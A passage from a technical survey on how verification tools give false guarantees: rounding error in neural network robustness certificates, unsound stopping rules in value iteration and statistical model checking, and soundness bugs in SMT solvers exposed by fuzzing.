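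Progress has been uneven. In 2023 ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts on these problems. The five team members, who all work on ESBMC, traced many of the errors to a faulty implementation of one of its proof techniques, which nobody had noticed until the first version of the benchmark appeared. ESBMC's 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version gave none but solved only 114.

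A correct proof of this kind still assumes that the compiler preserves the order of operations and that the processor and mathematical library behave as the verifier models them. The proof doesn't cover run-to-run variation on a graphics card, because the C program performs its operations in one fixed order. The method suits microcontrollers, small processors that can run the same C code the verifier analysed.

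### Adding an error bound to a real-arithmetic proof

Murray keeps a proof about the real-arithmetic network and adds a bound on how much rounding can change the deployed network's outputs. The method starts from the Lipschitz check in the previous section, under which an input counts as robust if the winning class's lead exceeds L × ε.

Murray obtained false certificates for ordinary test images by adding a constant of at least a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect from the output. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel and L stays the same, so the check cannot detect them.

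Increasing L does not help. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant L limits how fast the deployed network's output changes. Murray's corrected condition leaves L alone and subtracts two error terms:

m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m is the lead that the deployed network computes for the original input. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at that input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. The argument uses E₁ to get from the deployed network to the real-arithmetic one at the original input, L to get from the original input to the disturbed one in real arithmetic, and E₂ to get back to the deployed network at the disturbed input.

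Suppose m = 0.50, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3. The old check compares 0.50 with 0.45 and certifies the input with 0.05 to spare. Suppose also that the lead is a single sum of ten products whose absolute values add up to at most 6 for every allowed input. The previous section's bound on the rounding error of a sum then gives the following values.

| Format | E₁ and E₂, each | m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) | Certified? |
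|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 0.0000036 | 0.04999 | yes |
| Half precision | 0.029 | −0.009 | no |

Rounding errors build up from layer to layer. If D is the largest possible error in the values entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is roughly the most the layer can stretch its input and β is the rounding error the layer adds. With α = 2 and β = 0.001 in every layer, the bound grows from 0.001 after one layer to 0.003 after two and 0.007 after three. The certifier must also show that no value exceeds the largest number the format can store, because the error bounds no longer hold if one does.

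### What the error bound costs

Murray measured how many test inputs the network classified correctly and the certifier also certified as robust. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics. All networks ran in single precision.

| Network | Real-arithmetic check (%) | Corrected check (%) | Corrected check with measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
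| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The measurements in the last column come from running the same network in double precision before deployment. The worst-case bound assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which rarely happens. The double-precision run shows how large the values are near the test input and how much the single-precision result differs from the double-precision one. The double-precision run also has a tiny rounding error, and the certifier adds a bound for that too.

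The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The rounding bound grows with the size of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 images are large vectors with a small permitted disturbance. Relative to that disturbance, they are about six times as large as EMNIST images. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point.

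The corrected check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It also certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard disturbance sizes, so tampering with the weights leads to no certificate instead of a false one. In half precision it certified nothing on any network, which limits its use on hardware that relies on that format.

Other methods can lose far more of their verified images when they allow for rounding. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, verified between 41 and 74 per cent of the test images on four of these networks when Murray did not require it to account for the network's rounding. In its own single-precision mode, it verified at most 0.02 per cent.

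An error bound can also go into the equations that a verifier like MIPVerify gives to a solver. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built FMIPVerify this way in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. MILP stands for mixed-integer linear programming, the name for problems of the kind that MIPVerify's solvers handle. In a simplified version of the idea, the exact equation y = 2x + 1 becomes

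2x + 1 − e ≤ y ≤ 2x + 1 + e,

where e bounds the rounding error. If the solver correctly finds no violation under the looser constraints, none exists in the deployed network either. According to Murray, the evaluation of FMIPVerify used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table above.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no machine-checked proof, so its code remains in the trusted base. Murray developed both with the help of AI tools and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements.

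The error bound for sums holds for any order of addition, so in principle it covers a graphics card that adds the same products in a different order on each run. The Rocq proof fixes one order, though, and the experiments used a single CPU thread. The bound also wouldn't cover a switch to the Winograd algorithm, because Winograd computes different products. That algorithm accounted for many of the refuted claims that Jia and Rinard found.

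Ordinary software can also break the theory's assumptions. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces the numbers closest to zero with zero in single and double precision and offers no supported way to turn this off. An extension of the theory covers this behavior with slightly larger error terms, but Murray has not checked the extension in Rocq.

### Restricting the deployment

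If the deployed network always adds in one known order and format, outward-rounded intervals computed in that order and format are enough, as the previous section showed. A fixed order also removes one source of run-to-run variation.

This restriction slows computation, since graphics cards are fast partly because the software can choose how to split and order the work. Some software also makes the restriction hard to enforce. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch and Keras let users fix the algorithm for each layer but that ONNX Runtime does not.

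Integers avoid the problem in another way. With 64-bit integers, the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 1 in any order. A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate values as small integers, usually 8 bits long, each representing a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 1/256, rounding a product to the nearest multiple changes it by at most 1/512. Rounding each of 100 products before adding them may therefore produce a total error of 0.2, while adding the unrounded products and rounding the sum once produces an error of at most 0.002. A verifier therefore has to model where the rounding happens.

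Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, describe this integer arithmetic bit for bit, for processors without a floating-point unit. On most of their benchmarks, their method solved more problems than earlier methods based on bit-level logic. It took about a tenth of the time on problems that both solved. It still relies on a MILP solver, and an exact description of the network doesn't protect against the solver's rounding, which caused MIPVerify's false proofs.

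The proof applies only to the quantised network. Quantisation can change the label the network assigns to an image, so engineers have to verify the network after converting it.

The order of addition can change even an integer sum if the hardware clamps results that are too large. With 8-bit integers limited to 127, calculating 100 + 100 − 100 from left to right gives 27, but 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. If the sums never reach the limit, integer layers give the same result on every run, even on a graphics card. Any step still done in floating point may vary.

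All these proofs also assume that the stored weights do not change. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 3 into −125. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) includes such flips in the verification problem. Its tool, BFAVerifier, first computes bounds that cover the possible flips, then uses a MILP solver if those bounds are too loose to give an answer.

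### The implementation gap

The verified network can differ from the deployed one in more ways than rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues call the whole difference the "implementation gap". Developers write and train a network f in one program, then convert it into a file f* in the ONNX format for the verifier. The proof is about f*, but the application may run f, and no verified translation links the two. Most publications assume that the guarantee also holds for f.

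The ONNX file leaves more than the order of operations unspecified. At the time of the review, the format's documentation described convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition. Each verifier's developers must interpret every layer type and code it by hand. The average-pooling error that SoundnessBench exposed was in this kind of code.

The software that runs the network may introduce further differences. It may merge neighbouring layers to save time, or subtract the same number from every score before applying softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The subtraction prevents overflow and does not change the result in real arithmetic, but it alters the rounding.

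Cordeiro and colleagues cite two figures, but neither isolates the effect of running a finished network, with its weights fixed, on another machine. One is a 2.9 per cent difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, which produces different weights. The other, 6 per cent, includes the effects of camera noise and image processing.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that programming-language research has the right tools for this problem, since researchers can prove that a compiler preserves a program's meaning when translating it. They propose a single language for the network, its training, its number formats and its required properties. The language would have dependent types, which can include facts such as the size of an array or the range of its values, so that the compiler rejects code that violates them. A property written once would then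 apply to the program that actually runs.

Two languages for writing properties, CAISAR and Vehicle, are steps in this direction, but neither covers everything Cordeiro and colleagues ask for. They judge that α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier in several competitions, has none of the five language features they consider desirable.

The proposal addresses faults that an error bound cannot, such as a layer that the verifier and the application interpret differently. It is less useful when the network runs on a graphics card using the vendor's closed library. A compiler can prove that its output preserves the program's meaning, but once that output calls the vendor's code, the proof depends on the vendor disclosing how the code orders and rounds its operations.

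## Wrong probabilities from probabilistic model checkers

A probabilistic model checker computes a probability, and a wrong one can easily go unnoticed because no single run can confirm it. Value iteration, the usual way to compute this probability, long had a flaw in the method itself, not only in particular programs. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), until a few years earlier nobody knew when value iteration could safely stop, and every model checker relied on a best-effort rule without guarantees.

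### Value iteration

In a Markov decision process, a scheduler is a rule that makes all the free choices. Each scheduler gives a definite probability of reaching a chosen target, and the model checker searches for the largest or smallest of these probabilities. If the target is an accident, the largest probability is the worst case.

Value iteration keeps one number v(s) for each state s. It starts with 1 for target states and 0 for all others. At each step it recomputes the number for every non-target state:

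new v(s) = max over choices a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × v(s′).

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that choice a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. For the smallest probability, "min" replaces "max". After n iterations, v(s) is the best achievable probability of reaching the target within n steps, and it rises towards the true value as n grows. The 2021 review *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* notes that tools use value iteration more than any other method because it is fast and handles large models.

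The values usually approach the true answer without reaching it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Traditionally, it stops once a step changes every value by less than a small threshold.

Suppose that at each step an aircraft leaves the taxiway with probability 0.001, reaches the runway safely with probability 0.001, and otherwise keeps taxiing. Leaving and arriving are equally likely, so the probability that it eventually leaves is 0.5. There are no free choices here, and each step of value iteration computes

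new v = 0.001 + 0.998 × v.

| Step | Value | Change in this step | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.001998 | 0.000998 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 0.4325 | 0.000135 | 0.0675 |
| 3,452 | 0.4995 | 0.000000999 | 0.000498 |

With a threshold of 0.001, the program stops after the second step and reports a probability of about 0.002. If the requirement is that the aircraft leaves the taxiway with probability at most 0.01, the result is a false proof, because the true probability is fifty times the limit.

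The rule fails because a small change can leave a large error. Each step removes only 0.2 per cent of the error, so the remaining error is always 499 times the last change. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ gives a much better answer for this model, 0.4995, but no threshold is safe for every model. If leaving and arriving each had probability 10⁻⁷, the first step would change the value by only 10⁻⁷ and the program would stop, although the true answer would still be 0.5.

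Measuring the change relative to the current value does not fix the problem either. With a relative threshold of 0.1 per cent, value iteration on the original example stops at 0.334.

Apart from rounding errors, value iteration never overestimates the true probability, so a requirement such as "the robot delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.9" is safe to accept as soon as the computed value passes 0.9. But when the requirement sets an upper limit, such as a maximum probability of an accident, stopping early can produce a false proof.

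Stopping value iteration too early can also produce bad plans. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how users of Storm can extract the best scheduler as well as the probability. If the free choices in the model belong to a robot, that scheduler is the robot's plan. For example, a robot might have to commit to one of two routes. The first succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise fails at once. The second behaves like the taxiway example, with success in place of departure, and works half the time. With a threshold of 0.001, value iteration stops when its estimate for the second route is only about 0.003, so the robot takes the first.

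### Wrong answers from real tools

In *Reachability in MDPs* (2014), Haddad and Monmege described the lack of a sound stopping rule as an open problem and proposed a solution. Baier, Klein and colleagues then ran existing model checkers on a small model by Haddad and Monmege in *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2017). The model has 41 states, and the correct answer is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, MRMC returned 0, and IscasMC also failed.

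This model was designed to produce a wrong probability, and nobody seems to have measured how often PRISM, Storm or mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset, returns one on ordinary models. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) write in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that plain value iteration usually delivers tight lower bounds, which suggests that large errors are uncommon. But users cannot tell from the output whether their model is an exception. The risky models are those in which each step has a tiny chance of settling the outcome, and a long mission with rare failures can easily produce one.

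### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege's solution, interval iteration, runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and gives lower bounds. The other gives upper bounds by starting from 1 in every state except those from which the system is already known never to reach the target. The true probability always lies between the two bounds, so the program can stop when they are close enough.

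In the taxiway example, the upper bound starts at 1 and falls to 0.999, then 0.998002. After n steps the gap between the bounds is 0.998ⁿ. Interval iteration needs 3,451 steps to bring the gap below 0.001, whereas the traditional rule stopped after two.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, give a machine-checked proof that the bounds converge. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every state can reach a final outcome, whatever the scheduler does. After n × I steps the gap is at most

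(1 − η^I)ⁿ.

For the taxiway, η is 0.001 and I is 1, so the theorem guarantees a gap below 0.001 within 6,905 steps, twice as many as the example needs. The guarantee becomes very weak when I is large, but Kohlen and colleagues found that most models converge much faster than the theorem guarantees.

### Loops in which a scheduler can stay forever

The upper bound can get stuck if the scheduler is able to postpone the outcome indefinitely. Suppose the aircraft stands at a junction where it may hold its position or turn. Turning takes it off the taxiway with probability 0.5 and ends safely otherwise. The largest probability of leaving is 0.5, since holding only delays the turn. But the rule for the upper bound u is

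new u = max(u, 0.5),

where u stands for holding and 0.5 for turning. Starting from 1, the upper bound stays at 1 for ever. The lower bound reaches 0.5 in one step and also stays there, so the gap never closes.

The smallest probability has a similar problem. It is 0, because a scheduler that always holds never leaves the taxiway, but its upper bound follows min(u, 0.5), which drops to 0.5 and stays there.

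The hold loop is a simple case of an end component, a group of states and choices within which a scheduler can stay forever and move from any state to any other. When an end component has two or more states, they can keep each other's upper bounds too high. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) shows this with two states whose upper bounds stay at 1 because each takes its value from the other.

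The remedy is to change the model before iterating. For the largest probability, the program merges each end component into a single state, keeps the choices that lead out of it and deletes those that only lead back. At the junction, this leaves only the turn, and the upper bound falls to 0.5 at the first step. If a component has no exit and does not contain the target, the program treats it as failure to reach the target. Merging does not change the answer, because a scheduler inside the component can reach any of its exits with certainty.

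For the smallest probability, the program can treat every end component outside the target as failure to reach it, even one with exits, because a scheduler can avoid the target by staying inside. The same shortcut would be wrong for the largest probability, where it would give 0 at the junction instead of 0.5 and so falsely prove safety. Trusting the result therefore also requires trusting the step that prepares the model.

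### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Interval iteration can be slow, and two later methods often reach a guaranteed answer in fewer steps. Quatmann and Katoen developed the first in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). It tracks both the probability p of having reached the target within k steps and the probability r that the outcome is still open. In the taxiway example an open outcome leaves the aircraft where it started, so the true value V satisfies V = p + r × V, which gives

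V = p / (1 − r).

After a single step, p is 0.001 and r is 0.998, so V is exactly 0.5. In a model with several undecided states and no free choices, the smallest and largest of these ratios give the two bounds. Free choices make the calculation harder, because the scheduler that is best for k steps may not be best in the long run.

The original version of sound value iteration does not work on models with end components. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) extends the method to these models. In an example from the paper's 2025 version, reaching a precision of 10⁻⁶ takes one step with sound value iteration and 682 with interval iteration.

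Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, runs ordinary value iteration until the changes are small, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. It then applies one more iteration step to the guess. If that step raises none of the guessed values, the guess is a true upper bound. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) applies the same scheme to programs with recursion.

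Suppose value iteration on the taxiway example has stopped at 0.002 and the program guesses an upper bound of 0.003. One step raises 0.003 to 0.003994, so the guess fails and the iteration continues. At 0.4995 the program guesses 0.5005. One step lowers this to 0.500499, so 0.5005 is a valid upper bound. The method does not need to merge end components beforehand.

New methods can also contain errors. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also found that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards diverges on some inputs.

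### Rounding

The guarantee of interval iteration assumes exact arithmetic, but model checkers use floating-point numbers for speed. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, warns that the rounding errors may accumulate and interact in ways that are hard to predict. Even one rounding error can change the verdict when the probability is close to the threshold being checked. For example, a machine that keeps three decimal digits and rounds to the nearest number stores 1/3 as 0.333. If the tool uses 0.333 as an upper bound, it will wrongly conclude that the probability is at most 0.333.

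Hartmanns's remedy, which he implemented in the Modest Toolset, is to set the processor to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as careful neural network verifiers also do. The bounds remain valid, but they may stop changing before they meet. On the three-digit machine, with one rounding per step, the lower bound in the taxiway example stays at 0.1 because the next value, 0.1008, rounds down to 0.1. The upper bound stays at 0.999. The resulting interval contains the true answer but is too wide to be of much use. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so the bounds usually get far closer before they stop.

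### Certificates for probabilities

A proposed upper bound on a probability is easy to check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) bases a certificate on the test from optimistic value iteration. The certificate lists a claimed upper bound x(s) for every state s, and the checker performs one step of value iteration on the list. If no value increases, all the claimed bounds are correct.

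Value iteration starts from 0, below the claimed values. If no value in one list exceeds its counterpart in another, that remains true after a step is applied to both lists. Applying a step to the claimed values does not raise them. So value iteration never exceeds the claimed values, and neither does its limit, the true probability.

This check would have exposed the false taxiway proof. The claim "at most 0.002" fails because one step gives 0.002996, while "at most 0.51" passes because one step gives 0.50998.

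Lower bounds need more evidence. At the junction, the largest probability of leaving the taxiway is 0.5, but a claim that it is at least 0.9 would seem to pass. One step gives max(0.9, 0.5) = 0.9, so the value does not fall, but only because holding returns to the junction and reuses the claimed value. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a count of steps to the target for each state, using only choices that justify the claimed value. For 0.9, the only such choice is to hold, which never gets closer to the target, so no finite count exists and the checker rejects the claim. For 0.5, the turn qualifies and can reach the target in one step.

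The certificates also cover expected rewards, such as the average energy a robot uses before it reaches its goal. If each attempt to reach the goal uses 1 unit of energy and succeeds half the time, the expected energy x satisfies x = 1 + x/2. The right solution is 2, but infinity also satisfies the equation, so a certificate for an infinite value must also show that the robot might never reach its goal.

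Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and checked them with exact fractions. When Storm computed exact probabilities by policy iteration, a method that repeatedly improves a scheduler, all the certificates were valid. Interval iteration in floating point with ordinary rounding produced many invalid ones. An error in the last digit is enough to make a value rise when it should not, so the invalid certificates do not mean that Storm's probabilities were badly wrong. Directed rounding helped, as did a smoothed update that replaces each value with a weighted average of the old value and the new one.

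The paper reports that, between them, exact policy iteration and the best floating-point variant solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, although the benchmarks it describes add up to 437. Adding certificates usually no more than doubled the running time of exact policy iteration and made interval iteration take 1.5 to 4 times as long. Storm typically finished within a minute on models of up to 100,000 states and ran out of time on models with more than ten million.

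The team also proved a checker correct in Isabelle. The checker usually takes less than 30 seconds on models of up to about a million states, and much of that time is spent reading the files. The proof does not cover the code that reads those files or the part of Storm that builds the Markov decision process from the user's description. If Storm drops a transition while building the model, the certificate will be valid for the wrong model. Still, checking certificates helped the team find and fix bugs in its own additions to Storm.

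### An interval-iteration program verified in Isabelle

Kohlen and colleagues instead proved the program itself correct. They first proved in Isabelle that interval iteration gives valid bounds and converges when the arithmetic is exact. They then refined the algorithm step by step into a program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code, and proved at each step that the result still met the specification. They replaced real numbers with floating-point numbers that lie below the true value for lower bounds and above it for upper bounds, so the bounds stay valid.

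The final theorem shows that the program is sound, meaning that for any well-formed model, the two numbers it returns for each state enclose the true probability. This holds however early the iteration stops, so a poor stopping rule can make the interval too wide but not wrong. The team proved convergence only for the program's exact-arithmetic counterpart, so the floating-point bounds are not guaranteed to come close together.

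The team put the verified program into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark instances with one million to 100 million states. The bounds converged to within 10⁻⁶ of each other on every instance. The program was about as fast as mcsta's two unverified versions, which is unusual, since verified programs have often been slower by orders of magnitude.

On these benchmarks, the verified program's results differed by well under 10⁻⁶ from those of the unverified version, which uses standard rounding to the nearest number. This rounding did no visible harm, but it could still change a verdict if the true probability were extremely close to the limit.

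Several steps remain unverified. The model checker reads the model, builds its states and merges the end components before the verified program starts, and a small piece of code converts mcsta's fractions into floating-point bounds. A wrong merge, like the one that gives 0 at the junction, would lead to correct bounds for the wrong model. Three members of the team had already verified an algorithm that finds end components, and the team plans to verify the merging next.

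The verified program handles larger models than the certificate approach does, but it covers only reachability probabilities, and any improvement to it requires new proofs. With certificates, developers can change the model checker freely, because only the certificate checker has to be proved correct.

### Confidence intervals that miss the truth too often

Some models are too large to explore state by state. Statistical model checking instead simulates many random runs and estimates the probability from the share that reach the target. It produces a confidence interval, and a 95 per cent interval should contain the true value in at least 95 per cent of repetitions. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a tool sound if its intervals miss the true value no more often than the stated confidence level allows.

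The textbook interval, which treats the estimate as normally distributed, fails this test for rare events. Suppose the true probability of leaving the taxiway is 0.001 and the tool simulates 100 runs. In about 90 per cent of such experiments, no simulated aircraft leaves the taxiway. The estimate and its estimated spread are then both 0, so the nominal 95 per cent interval contains only 0 and misses the true value. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the count, runs from 0 to 0.036 for the same data and includes the true value.

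Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities use a sound method. When the user fixes the width of the interval, only two of ten do. PRISM's simulator uses an unsound interval in both cases. SMC Storm, a new tool for robotic systems, uses a method that seems to work in practice but lacks a complete proof.

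Fixing the width of the confidence interval is risky because many tools check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The width depends on the same random results as the estimate, so the tool tends to stop when chance has made the interval look more precise than it is. UPPAAL SMC uses the Clopper–Pearson interval this way, so the guarantee that the interval has for a fixed number of runs no longer holds.

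To see whether this matters on real models, Budde and colleagues estimated expected rewards on 44 benchmark instances. They computed each 95 per cent interval 5,000 times and counted how often it contained the reference value.

| Method | Instances clearly below 95 per cent | Lowest share of correct intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval, 1,000 runs | 10 | 90.8% |
| Student's t interval, 1,000 runs | 9 | 90.2% |
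| Stop when the interval is narrow | 16 | 72.3% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 runs | 0 | 100% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 1,000 runs | 0 | 99.9% |

With a fixed number of runs, the shortfall was small: the normal interval was correct 94.6 per cent of the time on average. The shortfall was larger when runs were stopped early. But a rare, very large reward can make even the fixed-size interval unreliable. In an example with an expected reward of 1, the normal interval from 500 runs contained the true value only 39 per cent of the time. A reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 has this effect, because there is about a 61 per cent chance that it never occurs in 500 runs.

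Sound methods for estimating probabilities need not take much computation. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 simulation runs, while the Okamoto bound, the sound method that most tools chose, needs 18,445. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson and have made it the default in modes, the Modest Toolset's statistical model checker.

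Expected rewards are harder to estimate than probabilities. The two sound methods in the table require a known maximum reward, and when the user fixed the width of the interval, Hoeffding's inequality ran out of time on 39 of the 44 instances. If a robot can keep retrying, a reward such as its total energy use has no maximum, and no number of simulated runs alone can rule out a rare, enormous value. In such cases, modes reports only a lower bound, which approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. This bound can show that the robot will use at least a certain amount of energy on average, but it can't show that the battery will suffice.

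Simulation also needs a rule for the free choices. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues turned each Markov decision process into a purely random model by picking among the options at each choice with equal probability. In the earlier example of the car and the pedestrian, the pedestrian would then step into the road half the time, and the probability of a miss would be 0.01. The worst-case probability is 0.02, which a valid confidence interval around 0.01 may exclude.

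## Faults in general-purpose solvers and proof assistants

Many verifiers use a general-purpose tool for part of their reasoning. MIPVerify relies on Gurobi, and ESBMC, one of the software verifiers tried on neural network code, relies on SMT solvers. Some of the strongest guarantees so far depend on proof assistants. Kohlen and colleagues proved their interval-iteration program correct in Isabelle, and Murray checked the theory of rounding error in Rocq. If one of these tools gives a false answer, any result that depends on that answer may be false too.

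### What an SMT solver does

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The theories are sets of rules for integers, real numbers, floating-point numbers, text and other kinds of data. The leading solvers are Z3 and cvc5, the successor of CVC4.

A verifier can check that the earlier two-neuron network, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), satisfies f(x) ≤ 1.5 for x between 0 and 2. It negates the property and gives the solver the formula "x lies between 0 and 2, and f(x) > 1.5". One part of the solver picks a case, and another tests whether the arithmetic in that case is possible. The cases here are x ≤ 1, where f(x) = x, and x > 1, where f(x) = 1. Neither allows a value above 1.5, so the solver returns "unsat" and the property holds.

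As with neural network verifiers, a wrong "sat" is easier to catch than a wrong "unsat", because the solver normally supplies values that anyone can check. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) call a wrong "unsat" critical because a verifier that relies on the solver may then approve incorrect code.

### Generating formulas with a known answer

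Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. A crash is easy to notice, but to recognise a wrong answer the tester has to know the right one. Mansur and colleagues built STORM, a fuzzer that creates formulas known to have a solution. It is unrelated to the model checker Storm.

Suppose an existing test formula contains the conditions x > 3 and x + y = 5. STORM assigns values to the variables, say x = 1 and y = 4, which make the first condition false and the second true. It then combines conditions into larger ones with "and" and "not", tracking whether each is true for those values. To build the new formula, it uses the true conditions as they are and negates the false ones. The new formula might require "not (x > 3)" together with "x + y = 5 and not (x > 3)". However complicated the formula becomes, x = 1 and y = 4 still satisfies it, so any solver that returns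 "unsat" has made a critical error.

Small changes in structure can be enough to trigger one. With a particular simplification procedure switched on, Z3 wrongly found no solution to

(not B) and not ((not A) and B) and A,

although A = true and B = false solves it. The shorter formula "(not B) and A" means exactly the same and did not trigger the bug.

Mansur and colleagues ran the fuzzer STORM on seven established solvers and found 29 critical bugs in three of them. Developers had fixed 19 by the time the paper appeared. One bug, in a component of Z3 that handles text, had gone undetected for a long time even though other fuzzers had been testing that type of solver.

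Semantic fusion, a method by Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, combines two formulas that are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. The documentation of their tool, yinyang's *Fusion*, describes the steps. Start with x > 5 and y < 3, which have nothing to do with each other. Add a new variable z = x + y, and replace x in the first formula by z − y. The result is

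z = x + y, z − y > 5, y < 3.

Any solutions to the two original formulas also solve the new one. For example, x = 6 and y = 2 give z = 8. But the solver now has to reason about all three variables together.

OpFuzz, a later tool by the same team, gives up the known answer in exchange for simplicity. It swaps one operator for another that fits in the same place, such as ">" for "=", and compares the answers of two solvers. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, report that the whole tool takes 212 lines of code. Two swaps produced the formula

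2a/a = a/a = 1,

for which Z3 answered "unsat". For any a other than zero, that answer would be right. But the solvers' common input language leaves the result of division by zero open, so with a = 0 both quotients become 0/0 and may equal 1. Like any comparison between tools, OpFuzz cannot find an error that both solvers make.

### How many wrong answers the campaigns found

| Fuzzer | Solvers tested | Confirmed bugs | Soundness bugs |
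|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang (semantic fusion), four months | Z3, CVC4 | 45 | 29 |
| STORM | seven solvers | 29 | 29 |
| OpFuzz, one year | Z3, CVC4 | 819 | 184 |
| Once4All, 2025–26 | Z3, cvc5 | 43 | 4 |

The figures in the last column are not strictly comparable. STORM's paper counts only false "unsat" answers. The OpFuzz count includes both false "sat" and false "unsat" answers, so some of its 184 soundness bugs may be unable to produce a false proof. The share of bugs that are soundness bugs, which ranges from 64 per cent for YinYang to about 9 per cent for Once4All, also depends on which parts of a solver each fuzzer exercises.

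OpFuzz showed that these solvers were less reliable than they had seemed. Between April 2015 and October 2019, before the fuzzing campaigns, Z3 had fewer than 150 reports of soundness bugs, and nearly all such bugs were discovered when an application received a wrong answer. OpFuzz found 157 soundness bugs in Z3 in one year, along with 27 in CVC4, which had a reputation for stability. Of the 819 bugs OpFuzz found in total, 489 occurred in the solvers' default settings. *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that another fuzzer, Falcon, found 518 confirmed bugs in the same two solvers in six months.

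In a thesis covering five years of this work, Winterer counts 1,825 bugs in Z3 and CVC4/cvc5, including 483 soundness bugs. Developers had fixed 349 of the soundness bugs, leaving 134 open at the time. An undated tally on the project's website, testsmt, suggests that most of the open ones are in Z3. It lists 130 unfixed soundness bugs in Z3 and 9 in CVC4/cvc5. Winterer nevertheless finds that newer versions of both solvers give correct answers more often than older ones.

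New code keeps introducing bugs into solvers. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate test formulas for each theory, including recent additions that older fuzzers cannot reach. Of about ten million formulas, 727 triggered a bug, and after removing duplicates the team reported 45 bugs. Thirty-five were crashes, six were "sat" answers with invalid values, and four were soundness bugs. Most were present only in development versions, but three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

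Fuzzing has not found every error, and even a large number of test formulas can leave much of a solver's code untested. In a 24-hour trial, none of the fuzzers that Sun and colleagues compared reached much more than half of the code in either solver tested. Users also still find errors. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one, caused by a misplaced overflow check, that the company found while testing its own verifier for cryptographic programs.

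A bug in text handling hardly matters for a neural network verifier, because its formulas contain arithmetic. The bug counts also don't measure how likely an ordinary query is to get a wrong answer. Once4All needed on average nearly 14,000 attempts to trigger a bug, even with formulas derived from ones that had broken solvers before, and most of the bugs it found were crashes. A false "unsat" is therefore probably rare in normal use. But a verifier may send a solver thousands of queries for one proof, and the answers alone don't show which one is wrong. A separate program can check them if the solver also writes out its proofs.

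### Making every proof pass through a small kernel

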